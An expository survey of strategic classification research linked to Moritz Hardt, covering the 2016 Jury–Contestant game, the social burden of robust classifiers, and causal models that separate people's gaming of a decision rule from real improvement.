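# Strategic Classification and the Path to Performative Prediction in Moritz Hardt's Research

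## The 2016 model of people gaming a classifier

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change their features to get a better decision from a published classifier. A classifier is a rule that maps a person's recorded features to a decision, such as whether to approve a loan or admit a student. Machine learning builds such rules from past examples and relies on new cases resembling them. People who know the rule have a reason to change their features, which can make new cases differ from the past examples.

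The field's standard example comes from *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015). A child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office could in theory use the book count as a predictor. But books are cheap, and if parents learn that the count matters, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the count then predicts very little. This is a case of Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Buying the unread books is gaming, which means changing one's features to get a better decision without changing the quality that the decision should depend on.

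Moritz Hardt wrote *Strategic Classification* with Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. They posted it in 2015 and presented it at a theory conference in 2016, the year later work cites. Hardt then co-wrote two sequels while at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) measured the burden that defences against gaming place on the people being classified. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguished gaming from real improvement.

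All three papers predate Hardt's department, Social Foundations of Computation, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Hardt joined the institute part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022, according to the institute's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*. The first paper on performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict, also came earlier, in 2020. Performative prediction is now one of the department's main subjects.

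Researchers had treated classification as a contest before 2015. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled it as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's gain is the classifier designer's loss. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2011 model by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in which the designer commits to a rule first, and a single opponent then shifts the whole data distribution, with a penalty equal to the squared distance of the shift. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters let each person move only their own data point, and they allowed both sides to gain, as when a good college admits a good student. They also measured success on the whole population instead of a sample, so they had to prove that a rule learned from a sample generalizes to the population.

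### The game between Jury and Contestant

The model has two players. Jury designs the classifier, and Contestant stands for the people who face it. Both players know the population X, the distribution D from which people come, and the target classifier h, which gives each person's true label, +1 or −1. They also know the cost function c(x, y), which gives what it costs a person to move from features x to features y. The order of moves is fixed:

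1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every point in X either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant, having seen f, sends each person x to new features Δ(x), which may be x itself.

Jury's payoff is the probability, over people drawn from D, that h(x) = f(Δ(x)). Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). So Jury has to label people correctly according to the features they started with, while seeing only the features they ended up with.

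Contestant's best response is the change of features that maximises the gain from the decision minus the cost of the change. Someone whom f already accepts has no reason to move. Someone whom f rejects gets −1 by staying and 1 − c(x, y) by moving to an accepted point y, so moving is better whenever the cost is below 2. This threshold is the difference between −1 and +1, and it sets the scale for all costs in the model. At a cost of exactly 2, the person is indifferent and, by convention, stays.

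Jury commits first, so this is a Stackelberg game. Its Stackelberg equilibrium is the best rule for Jury, given that everyone else will best-respond to it. Hardt and colleagues call Jury's accuracy under that rule the strategic maximum.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a family truly qualifies if it owns at least 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.1. No family will buy 20 or more books, because 20 books cost 2. If Jury publishes the true standard as its threshold, families with 81 to 99 books will buy enough to reach 100, so every family with more than 80 books gets in. With one family at each count from 1 to 200, Jury misjudges those 19 families.

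A threshold of 120 excludes those 19 and restores accuracy. (The one exception is the family with exactly 100 books, which would have to pay 2, exactly what it would gain, and so buys nothing. The paper's main proof assumes that such ties don't occur.) But the qualified families with 101 to 119 books now have to buy 190 books in total to meet a threshold that Jury raised because of other people. Jury's payoff doesn't count that spending, an omission that the 2019 paper took up. Dong and colleagues raised a similar worry that the optimal spam filter may reach its accuracy only if honest senders alter their emails too.

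### Separable costs and a single threshold

With one feature, finding the best rule is easy. With many, f could accept any region of a high-dimensional space, and Jury would have to work out how everybody responds to each possible region. Hardt and colleagues made the problem manageable by restricting the cost function. A cost is separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

so that start and destination contribute separately. (Every value of c₁ must also occur as a value of c₂, which ensures that there is always a free option.) The natural case is one where each set of features has a price, and moving costs the difference in price, or nothing if the destination is cheaper. Books fit this well: going from 50 to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost.

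Under a separable cost, the lowest-cost way to get accepted is to move to the same point for everybody. Let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the points that f accepts. A person at x gets in exactly when s − c₁(x) is below 2, so even a classifier with an intricate acceptance region ends up accepting the same people as the rule "accept if c₂ is at least s". Jury therefore only needs to search for the number s.

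This also limits what Jury can achieve. Two people with the same c₁ get the same result, even if their true labels differ. The paper guarantees that Jury comes close to the strategic maximum, but that maximum may be hardly better than treating everyone alike if true labels have little to do with c₁.

In practice Jury will not know every true label. In the statistical version of the game Jury knows the cost function and has m labelled examples drawn from D, with their original features. Algorithm 1 of the paper then runs as follows:

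1. For each example xᵢ, take as a candidate threshold the largest value of c₂ that lies between c₁(xᵢ) and c₁(xᵢ) + 2. This is roughly the strictest rule that xᵢ could still afford to meet. Add infinity as a last candidate, which rejects everybody.
2. For each candidate s, work out who would get in after gaming, namely those with c₁ of at least s − 2, and count the examples on which this disagrees with the true label.
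3. Publish the rule "accept if c₂(x) ≥ s" for the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

In the book example, a sampled family with exactly 100 books has a price of 10. This gives a candidate cutoff of 12, or 120 books, which makes no errors on the sample. If the smallest qualified collection in the sample is 103 books, the algorithm instead publishes a cutoff of 123 books and wrongly rejects the few qualified families just above 100. More examples bring the cutoff closer to 120, so fewer qualified families are rejected.

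There are at most m + 1 candidates, and checking one takes a single pass through the data. Surprisingly, the method stays fast even when h belongs to a class that is hard to learn, where a moderate number of examples would determine the rule in principle but nobody knows how to find it efficiently. Jury doesn't have to find h, only the best threshold, because people's movements blur any finer structure h has.

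With probability at least 1 − δ, the published rule comes within ε of the strategic maximum. For one fixed target, a sufficient condition on the number of examples is

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The required number of examples is polynomial in 1/ε, but the constants are loose, and ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence requires roughly 400,000. A stronger version of the theorem covers a class of targets learned from the same data, such as when a school first predicts grades and later wants to find basketball players, but it adds a term for the richness of the class.

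In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) later explained more neatly why a modest number of examples is enough. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and it governs how many examples learning requires. Sundaram and colleagues defined a version based on the labels after people have responded, and proved that under separable costs it is at most 2 for any family of rules. This recovers the 2016 learnability result and extends it to people who differ in how much they want to be accepted.

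### Where efficient algorithms stop

Many plausible costs, including ordinary straight-line distance, are not separable. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable ones, as when a person can choose the least costly of k options. Jury then searches for k thresholds at once, and the running time grows like m to the power k. Any cost function on a finite population has this form for some k, but k can be as large as the square of the population size, so the extension is useful only when k is small.

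"Strategic Classification" proves that the problem is computationally hard for general costs. If the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and no detour costs less than the direct move, then computing the strategic maximum to within |X|^−η is NP-hard for any constant η > 0. No efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even when Jury knows every true label, so more data would not help.

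The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. It turns the list into a population in which some points stand for terms and others for pairs of terms that do not contradict each other. Every move has a cost of either 1.5, which is low enough to be worthwhile, or 2.5, which is too high. Rejecting everybody gives Jury a baseline score, which it can beat only by accepting points that together pick one term from each clause without contradiction. Such a choice exists exactly when the clauses are satisfiable, so anyone who could compute Jury's best score could solve 3SAT.

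The theorem does not rule out an efficient method that always gets within, for example, one percentage point of the optimum, because its tolerance shrinks as the population grows. The population in the proof is also contrived, as is usual in such arguments. However, Sundaram and colleagues found NP-hardness in the more everyday setting of fitting linear classifiers, when people's preferences about the outcome can differ freely.

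### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on 7,076 tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about places. Of the data set's 60 features, they kept the 15 that earlier work had found most discriminative and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. They set the costs by hand and called the values "rather arbitrary". The costs reflect lost revenue more than effort, since a spammer can delete a web address in a second, but then the message has no point. They therefore gave removing web addresses or phone numbers a coefficient of magnitude 1, the same as gaining followers, and gave adding words or capital letters 0.1.

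A test in which spammers followed exactly these costs would have been unfair to any ordinary classifier, so "Strategic Classification" introduced errors into the costs its algorithm assumed. The simulated spammers followed a "true" cost that blended the linear cost with a squared-distance term, which breaks separability. The algorithm used a linear cost with random noise in its coefficients. The tests also varied how far spammers would go. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes with a flat boundary and does not account for gaming.

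The plotted curves show the SVM falling behind with even a small amount of gaming, and the new algorithm keeping its lead under significant errors in the assumed costs. "Strategic Classification" also tests hybrids that mix the SVM's weights into the assumed cost, and these were more accurate over a range of settings. When the assumed cost uses only the SVM's weights, the hybrid differs from the plain SVM only in its threshold, so a designer who trusts an existing classifier can keep it and change its threshold.

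This is decent evidence that the method tolerates a somewhat wrong cost function, but not evidence of how real spammers behave, because the same kind of model generated all of the simulated moves.

### What the model takes for granted

Tolerating a wrong cost assumption in one experiment also does not guarantee tolerance on other data. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes a 2024 proof by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld for linear classifiers and distance-based costs. They showed that a learner who commits to one assumed cost can have no useful guarantee that holds for all data unless the assumption is exactly right.

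Dong and colleagues had already dropped the assumption of a known cost. Their algorithm classifies people one at a time and receives only their altered features, without the original features or the costs, which may differ from person to person. Over many rounds, its average loss still approaches that of the best fixed linear classifier, taking into account how people would have responded to that classifier. The method requires repeated deployment on real people and a cost function that meets certain conditions on its shape. Squared distance meets them, but the linear cost used in the spam experiment does not.

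The model also assumes that everyone finds the easiest way past the rule and takes it. Milli and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to do this exactly, and later work built on that doubt. In the book example, if no family reacts, the threshold of 120 wrongly rejects 20 qualified families, while the naive threshold of 100 produces no errors. Those rejections do as much damage as gaming would have done under the naive threshold.

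Jury's score compares each decision with h at the person's original features, so in this model nothing people do can make them more deserving. That is reasonable when people buy books they don't read. It is wrong when a borrower pays off old debts to raise a credit score, because the model could count accepting that borrower as an error. Miller and colleagues later interpreted the true classifier h as the strongest possible causal model.

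### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Jury publishes its classifier f in this model, although concern about gaming is a common reason for keeping classifiers secret, notably in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. They added that regulation sometimes requires openness. They hoped that robust classifiers could perform about as well as secret ones, but accepted that the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases. Podimata calls the assumption of full knowledge "far from the truth", because people adapt to decision rules but seldom have full information about them.

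In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as a robust classifier's error when people respond to their own estimate of it, minus its error when they know it. They ran the 2016 algorithm on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, using the platform's risk scores as the true labels. Simulated borrowers either knew the rule or estimated it from a sample of past decisions. When they knew it, the algorithm came close to the 84% accuracy that a simple linear classifier reaches when nobody games it. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had few examples, and still by about 4 when each had 4,096.

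Small misjudgements do so much harm because people move only far enough to reach what they think is the boundary. A family with 110 books that believes the bar is at 118 buys 8, and Jury rejects it. The price of opacity can also be negative, however, and the comparison assumes a firm that hides its rule but plans as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm could again learn a near-optimal rule if it could predict its users' guesses. A firm that hides its rule usually can't predict them.

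Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion for decisions made in sequence. Their applicants cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, with a discount factor γ that sets how slowly the weight on old rules declines. Compared with open publication, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. Applicants keep responding to old rules for a while even after the decision-maker has found the right one. In other cases the factor is the number of different starting points from which applicants can end up looking the same. These are worst-case results for deterministic algorithms, in a setting where some rule would classify everyone correctly. The applicants also see every past rule in full, so the results show that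 publishing late can backfire, but not that secrecy does.

The 2016 paper's scepticism about secrecy has held up fairly well, but full publication looks less certain to be the best alternative. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who announces several possible rules, one of which is real. An employer might say that the interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. In a synthetic test, a classifier trained without regard to gaming reached 62.9% accuracy once people responded, and one trained for full disclosure reached 88.4%. Announcing three candidate rules raised this to 99.2%. On US employment data, accuracy levelled off at an intermediate amount of ambiguity. The gains depend on simulated users who assume the worst and change their features only if every announced rule would then accept them. An applicant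 willing to prepare for one topic and hope it comes up would respond differently.

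## What robustness to gaming costs the people being classified

Milli and colleagues added to the model the cost to qualified people of meeting a raised threshold, which Jury's payoff had omitted. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that becomes more accurate despite gaming also raises the cost of acceptance for qualified people.

### Two ways to score a classifier

The 2019 game keeps the order of moves from 2016, with an institution in place of Jury. Labels are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, so the gain from acceptance is 1 instead of 2, and people will incur a cost of at most 1 to get it. A person's features x now determine only the outcome likelihood ℓ(x), the probability of a positive true outcome such as repaying a loan, rather than the true label itself.

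A cost function is outcome-monotonic if moving to features with the same or a lower outcome likelihood has zero cost and moving to features with a higher one has a positive cost. That positive cost must also increase as the destination's likelihood rises or the starting likelihood falls. The intuition is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

This assumes that people can switch at no cost between any two sets of features with the same likelihood, so a student could trade extracurricular activities for a higher test score. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, pointed out that real students can't do this, and Miller and colleagues later criticised the assumption on causal grounds.

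Milli and colleagues then score a classifier f on two measures:

- Institutional utility is the classifier's accuracy after people have responded to it, P(f(Δ(x)) = y).
- Social burden is the expected minimum cost that a truly qualified person must pay for acceptance. In symbols it is the average, over people with y = 1, of the lowest c(x, x′) among the points x′ that f accepts.

Social burden includes costs that nobody would incur. A qualified person who would have to incur a cost of 3 to be accepted adds 3 to the total, even if she would rather stay rejected. Milli and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on people responding optimally.

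### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Under an outcome-monotonic cost, everyone who wants to get past a classifier aims for the accepted features x with the lowest outcome likelihood ℓ(x), because reaching a higher likelihood costs more. If that lowest likelihood is τ, the classifier has the same accuracy and social burden as the rule "accept if ℓ(x) ≥ τ". The institution therefore only has to choose one number, as it does under the separable costs in "Strategic Classification" (2016).

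If nobody responded, the best threshold τ would be 0.5, which accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. Once people respond, this threshold also lets in some who start below 0.5. Raising τ first shuts out those least likely to be qualified, so accuracy rises. It peaks at τ*, the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the least likely person who still finds it worthwhile to reach the threshold started at exactly 0.5. Above τ*, the institution starts to turn away people who are probably qualified.

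Burden, meanwhile, never falls as τ rises, because a higher threshold is at least as hard to reach from any starting point. Theorem 3.1 of the paper combines the two facts to show that between 0.5 and τ*, every gain in accuracy comes with a higher burden, and both are highest at τ*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that outcome likelihoods are uniform on [0, 1] and that moving up from l to l′ costs 4(l′ − l). People will raise their likelihood by up to 0.25 to be accepted, so a threshold τ lets in everyone who starts at a = τ − 0.25 or above. Accuracy is then ½ + a − a², which is highest at a = 0.5, so τ* = 0.75. Among qualified people, l has density 2l, and those below the threshold face a cost of 4(τ − l) to reach it. The social burden, which is the average cost across all qualified people, is therefore (4/3)τ³.

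| Threshold τ | Accuracy if everyone best-responds | Accuracy if nobody responds | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.625 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.7475 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.56 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points and more than triples the burden. The share of qualified people rejected also grows from about 6% to 25%.

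### Stopping short of the most accurate threshold

As the threshold rises, accuracy levels off near its peak but the burden keeps growing, so the last gains in accuracy add the most burden per point. In the illustration, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.7 reduces accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point and the burden by almost a fifth.

Milli and colleagues argue that an institution that took burden into account would usually choose a threshold between 0.5 and τ*. For example, an aid organisation might use a classifier to identify people in need after a natural disaster. Those people may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict threshold is cruel, but a lenient one lets false claims use up scarce supplies. In another case, people take time to work out a new rule, as when self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book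 recommendations. An institution could therefore start at 0.5 and move gradually towards τ*. The table supports starting at 0.5, since the threshold of 0.75 is the worst of the four if nobody responds.

They also make a case for Nash equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice given what the other is doing. Here the institution does not commit first. It sees a crowd of people who have all moved to exactly τ, and it accepts them as long as at least half are qualified. If the cost is continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population, the thresholds that satisfy this form an interval that ends at τ*. In the illustration, the crowd's likelihoods run from τ − 0.25 to τ and average τ − 0.125, so the interval is [0.625, 0.75]. Every Nash threshold below τ* carries a lower burden than τ*. Michael Brückner and colleagues had already argued for Nash equilibria in 2012,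 because they thought real people don't respond optimally, which makes the Stackelberg rule too cautious. However, τ* is itself a Nash equilibrium, so this argument allows a more lenient threshold without giving the institution a reason to choose one.

Outside the model's assumptions, the trade-off can be milder. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, added social burden as a penalty when training linear classifiers on credit card data, with simulated responses. A mild penalty cut the burden substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, because several classifiers were about equally accurate and some imposed much less burden on users. Hikri and Rosenfeld found a stronger result in a synthetic test of announcing several possible rules. As the number of announced rules grew, accuracy rose, while social burden fell at first and only later rose slowly.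 Both papers used distance-based costs, which need not be outcome-monotonic. The theorem that any gain in accuracy raises the burden thus applies to outcome-monotonic costs, and a designer with many features may be able to do better.

### How the burden can fall unequally

For a population with two groups, a and b, Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the social burden on group b minus that on group a. A large gap may lead qualified people in group b not to apply, or leave those who are accepted worse off, for example with student loans to repay.

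Group b is disadvantaged in features if its qualified members tend to have lower outcome likelihoods than group a's. Formally, for every l strictly between 0 and 1, the share of qualified people whose outcome likelihood is at or below l is larger in group b than in group a. This can happen even when both groups have the same number of qualified people. For example, grammatical errors in a job application may suggest carelessness, so they lower the outcome likelihood even of a careful applicant who makes them because he or she is not a native speaker.

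The gap then widens as the threshold τ rises. With a linear cost of α per unit of likelihood, raising τ slightly adds the same amount to the cost of every qualified person below it, and group b has more such people. The gap is α times the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions up to τ. The theorem also covers differentiable separable costs and some others.

Group b is disadvantaged in costs if every move costs its members κ times as much as it costs group a's, with κ > 1. For instance, a wealthy user can buy followers on a social network, while others have to win them one by one. If qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap between the groups' burdens equals (κ − 1) times group a's burden, so it grows with that burden. With κ = 2 and the thresholds in the illustration, the gap would rise from 0.17 to 0.56.

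Unequal treatment also arises between individuals, regardless of group. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that deterministic thresholds inherently violate individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

### The credit score study

Milli and colleagues applied this to 301,536 FICO credit scores from the United States, rescaled to 0 to 100. The true outcome was repayment, defined as not falling 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The two groups were white and black borrowers.

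In the data, the probability of repayment rises with the score, so a threshold on the score works like a threshold on outcome likelihood. Black borrowers who repaid also tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, across the whole range, which is the disadvantage in features that the theorem requires.

The study assumes that borrowers game their scores and sets the cost of raising a score at α per point. It then computes the social gap for thresholds from 0 to 100. The gap rises throughout this range, as the theorem implies for score distributions ordered this way. A second calculation assigns black borrowers a higher cost per point, on the argument that the racial wage gap makes it harder for them to pay down debt, and the social gap then grows faster. Nobody measured α or the ratio between the groups' costs, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its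 size.

There is also some evidence against the assumed gaming. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, who also showed that the standard response model leads to optimal rules with the highest burden in a broad class of models, looked at FICO scores from 2003. Lenders commonly required 620 points for prime-rate loans. If borrowers best-responded to that cutoff, scores would pile up at 620 and leave an empty stretch just below it, but the distribution looks continuous. (Lenders may use different cutoffs and other information, which would blur the pattern.)

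This weakens the case for raising the threshold more than it weakens the concern about burden. A stricter threshold imposes a social burden even if people don't game, because qualified people still find it harder to be accepted. In that case, it also makes the institution's decisions less accurate.

### Errors and subsidies

Hu and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently and presented them at the same conference in 2019. Their model also has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, whose cost for any move is at least as high, but they study which people the institution misclassifies. The institution must use one rule for both groups. A threshold strict enough to keep out unqualified members of A will generally reject some qualified members of B, and one that is right for B will let in unqualified members of A. Any sensible compromise therefore errs only by accepting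 unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. Even a learner who knows everyone's costs can't avoid these errors, so the near-optimal guarantee from 2016 no longer holds.

Hu and colleagues proved that an obvious remedy, having the institution pay part of group B's costs, can make some candidates in both groups worse off and none better off. In their main example, features are uniform on [0, 1], and a candidate truly qualifies at 0.4 in group A and at 0.3 in group B. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its threshold at about 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly but wrongly admits members of A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. When it can subsidize group B, it covers about 44% of the group's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546.

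Only the institution gains. Members of A who had been accepted by mistake are now rejected. Qualified members of B between 0.3 and 0.348 are now rejected too, and the rest of B face a higher cost than before if they have to move, despite the help. Under the paper's cost functions, the cost for a member of B who starts at 0.35 rises from about 0.47 to about 0.99, almost the whole value of acceptance.

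The subsidy causes harm because it makes a stricter threshold attractive to the institution. Hu and colleagues note that the institution would avoid this harm if it offered the same subsidy and kept its decisions unchanged. The theorem shows that a subsidy can cause such harm, and they give further examples with linear costs, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

Podimata describes a 2023 study by Andrew Estornell and colleagues, who found that a classifier designed to equalise outcomes between groups can become less fair than an ordinary one once people game it. This happens when the classifier equalises outcomes by rejecting more of the advantaged group, but not when it does so by accepting more of the disadvantaged group.

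### Is social burden the right measure?

Social burden leaves out unqualified people, although they also spend money and effort. Milli and colleagues exclude them because acceptance may harm them, as when a borrower gets a loan and then defaults, so making acceptance easier may not benefit them. The researchers add that their results still hold, with a small change to one definition, if the average covers everybody.

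Their results are less secure if one replaces burden with the utility that qualified people get, which is the value of acceptance minus what they spend. The trade-off with accuracy remains, and in the illustration this utility falls from about 0.85 to 0.60 as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the social gap no longer has to widen, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. If the threshold is so high that nobody in either group thinks it worth reaching, both groups get nothing and the gap in utility disappears, whereas the gap in burden keeps growing as the threshold rises.

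An institution can also close the gap in burden between groups just by making things harder for those who are better off. For this reason, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, argue for watching the burden on the worst-off group. They study recourse, the steps a rejected person can take to reverse a decision, and agree that qualified people deserve special attention because the system's mistake forces them to act. Their training method gives more weight to qualified people with high burdens. In one test on census data, with groups defined by race, it cut the worst-off group's burden from 4.56 to 3.01 with no loss of accuracy. The gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because the other group's burden fell even further.

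The more basic objection is that effort can be worthwhile. Milli and colleagues limit their analysis to gaming, and they concede that some burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the same rule leads unqualified people to improve. Their credit study doesn't fit well within that limit, because they suggest that borrowers could raise their scores by earning more and paying off debt, and a borrower who does this has probably improved.

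## Telling gaming from improvement with causal models

A borrower who pays off debt has improved if doing so makes her less likely to default, and has gamed the lender if it doesn't. The 2016 and 2019 models leave out this causal question by holding true outcomes fixed. Miller and colleagues formally distinguished gaming from improvement in 2020.

The running example in Miller and colleagues' paper is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find this out contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better programmers, but if it only reveals skill, the company gets the same programmers with longer records. Past data may look identical in the two cases, since contributors are more skilled in both. Intuition can also mislead. The paper cites a 2016 study suggesting that rewards for punctuality, which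 sound sensible, did not make employees more productive.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Miller and colleagues require the graph to have no loops and the noise terms to be independent.

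Let X be an applicant's contributions and Y her skill. If contributions only reveal skill, the causal model contains an equation such as X := Y + noise, and the arrow runs from Y to X. If contributions build skill, the model contains Y := X + noise, and the arrow runs from X to Y.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. An applicant who decides to make five more contributions replaces the equation for X. In the first model, her skill doesn't change, because X doesn't appear in the equation for Y. In the second, her skill rises by five.

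A counterfactual applies an intervention to a person we already know something about. Suppose the second model holds and an applicant has 10 contributions and a skill of 12, so her noise term is 2. Had she made 15 contributions, the noise term would still be 2 and her skill would be 17. A company that sees only her features has to average over the noise terms consistent with those features.

### Improvement as a treatment effect

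For a classifier f, Miller and colleagues define improvement as

I(f) = E[Y′(U) − Y(U)].

Here U denotes a person's noise terms, Y(U) is her true outcome if she doesn't respond to f, and Y′(U) is her true outcome, with the same noise, after her best response to f. I(f) is therefore the average change in the true outcome that people's responses cause. Exposure to the classifier is the treatment, as exposure to a drug would be in a medical trial.

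Miller and colleagues say that f incentivizes improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. This broad definition of gaming covers rules that make people's true outcomes worse, and even a rule based on something nobody can change, for which I(f) is exactly zero. Because I(f) is an average, opposite effects on different people can cancel out, so the paper defines a second version for people who share the same features.

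### When rewarding a symptom works

An obvious shortcut would be to check whether the classifier uses non-causal features, meaning features that have no effect on Y. Miller and colleagues show with a small example that this check can fail. Their model has three equations, with independent standard normal noise:

X := U₁, Y := X + U₂, Z := Y + U₃.

For example, X could be practice, Y skill, and Z open-source contributions, which reveal skill but don't improve it here. The company sees only Z and uses it as the score, so f(z) = z. The cost of changing X by a and Z by b is ½(2a² − 2ab + b²), with cost matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. The negative off-diagonal entry means that practice makes contributing easier.

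An applicant maximises b minus this cost, which requires b = 2a and b − a = 1, so she raises X by 1 and Z by 2. Raising Z by 2 without the practice would cost 2, but with it the total cost is 1. Because X causes Y, her skill rises by 1, although the company rewards only contributions.

If the off-diagonal entries are +1 instead, contributing gets in the way of practising. The best response becomes −1 in X and +2 in Z, and skill falls by 1. I(f) goes from 1 to −1, even though the classifier and the causal graph haven't changed. To tell whether a rule invites gaming, a designer therefore needs to know both the causal graph and what people will do to meet the rule.

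### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues then ask how hard it is to find a rule that works. In their "good incentives problem", a designer who knows the cost function and the joint distribution of features and outcomes must find a classifier with I(f) > 0 or report that none exists. They prove that anyone who could always solve this problem could also determine the direction of cause and effect.

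The proof starts from a causal graph without its arrowheads, which shows which variables have a direct link but not which one is the cause. It then takes each link, say between A and B, and sets up an artificial incentive problem:

1. Treat B as the outcome to improve and the other variables as features, and add a copy of A that records its original value.
2. Make changes to A free and every other change too expensive to be worthwhile.
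3. Ask the solver for a classifier that improves B.

If A causes B, some change to A raises B on average, and a classifier can reward exactly that change, using the copy of A to base its target on where the person started. If B causes A, then A can't affect B, even indirectly, because the causal graph can't contain loops. No classifier can then improve B by rewarding changes to A, so the solver reports failure. One call to the solver per link is therefore enough to orient the whole graph.

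This assumes that for every arrow from A to B, some way of setting A, given the other variables, raises the average of B. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of models in which noise is added to each equation. The assumption fails if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. For example, X could be the stake in a fair bet and Y the winnings. A larger stake makes the winnings more variable but leaves their average at zero, so the solver would return failure and the procedure would draw the arrow in the wrong direction.

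Observational data often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow, so no method can solve every good incentives problem from such data alone. But the theorem is about a general solver, which the proof calls many times with invented costs. A school that rewards studying needs to know only that studying helps, and it could even choose the right rule by luck. Podimata calls designing good incentives "equivalent" to identifying the causal model, but the proof shows only that a general solver could be used to find causal directions, not that someone who knows the causal graph can easily find a good rule.

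Miller and colleagues also say that their results are "not hardness results per se". The theorem doesn't rule out experiments by the designer, which can reveal causes that passive observation can't.

### The 2019 cost assumption in causal terms

The 2020 paper makes a parallel argument about outcome-monotonic costs, which its three authors had assumed in 2019. In the causal version, an action has no cost if it doesn't raise a person's expected true outcome, and otherwise its cost grows with the size of the increase. Anyone with a procedure for constructing such cost functions from data could again orient the causal graph, using one call to the procedure per link. In a linear model, even a single such function reveals which features affect the outcome, and in which direction, through the costs of a unit increase and a unit decrease in each feature.

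However, the 2020 causal definition of cost differs from the original. Milli and colleagues defined costs by the outcome likelihood ℓ(x), which a lender can estimate from past records without knowing what causes repayment. They also considered only gaming, where no action raises the true outcome. The 2020 definition would assign zero cost to every action in that setting, so anyone could meet any threshold and the trade-off between accuracy and burden would disappear.

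The causal version better fits a 2019 model by Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, who explicitly assumed that changing features changes the outcome accordingly. But it exposes a weakness in the intuition behind the 2019 assumption. The intuition that repaying loans is harder than going bankrupt is about changing the outcome itself. If borrowers are only gaming, there is no general reason why the features that best predict repayment should be the hardest to fake.

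### Rewarding the right kind of effort

A designer who already knows what each kind of effort does can avoid the discovery problem. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) assume this knowledge, which Miller and colleagues count as causal knowledge. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator wants to encourage particular actions but sees only the resulting features, such as test scores.

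In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 to each score if spent studying, 3 to the test score if spent cheating, or 3 to the homework score if spent copying. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally and scores rise in proportion to effort, studying adds 2 to the average and cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies.

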